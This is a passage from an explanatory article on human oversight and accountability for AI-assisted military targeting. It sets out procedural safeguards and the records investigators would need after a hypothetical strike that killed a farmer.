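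Allied policies are not much more specific. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". At the UN talks in March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The word "care" matters because an operator who sincerely approves every target is still acting in good faith.

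The Cove suggests several procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each. A flag would mark suspect training data or a recent software update. A second officer would have to agree to the riskier strikes. A legal officer would ask five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

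That question is the most useful of the five, since an operator who can't answer it is relying on the score alone. But the legal officer in the scenario has only 30 seconds, or six seconds for each question and its answer. The flag would change the paperwork and trigger a later review, but it wouldn't stop a strike. If the target can wait, a flag should delay the strike, and the article includes a reminder to commanders that they can say no.

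### What to record

The Cove would have units record the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any warning about the training data. An investigator of the farmer's death would need somewhat more:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every score shown, including the one for "civilian" | What risk the operator could see |
| The threshold, who set it, when and why | Who accepted the risk, and whether they had a reason |
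| The time between display and decision | Whether the operator could have examined the target |
| The images, reports and warnings on the screen | Whether anything pointed to a farmer |
| The software version, its test conditions and who received the results | Whether the tester, maker or commander knew about snow |
| The state of the link and any order to stop | Whether anyone could have intervened |

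A log that covers only the operator would make a crumple zone more likely. For the approved strike at 97%, it would show the operator's name, the approval and the farmer's death, but not the missing winter tests. Investigators also need records of attacks that nobody complained about, for comparison. An operator who took four seconds over the farmer's truck and a minute over every other target was probably careless, but if every operator in the unit took four seconds, more of the responsibility may lie with the commander.

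Automatic engagement makes some of this evidence hard to keep. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits the target. If jamming has cut the link, it can't send back its last images, and investigators may never learn what its camera recorded beside the barn. The army can still store the threshold, the software and the test report on the ground before launch, which would show what the commander accepted.
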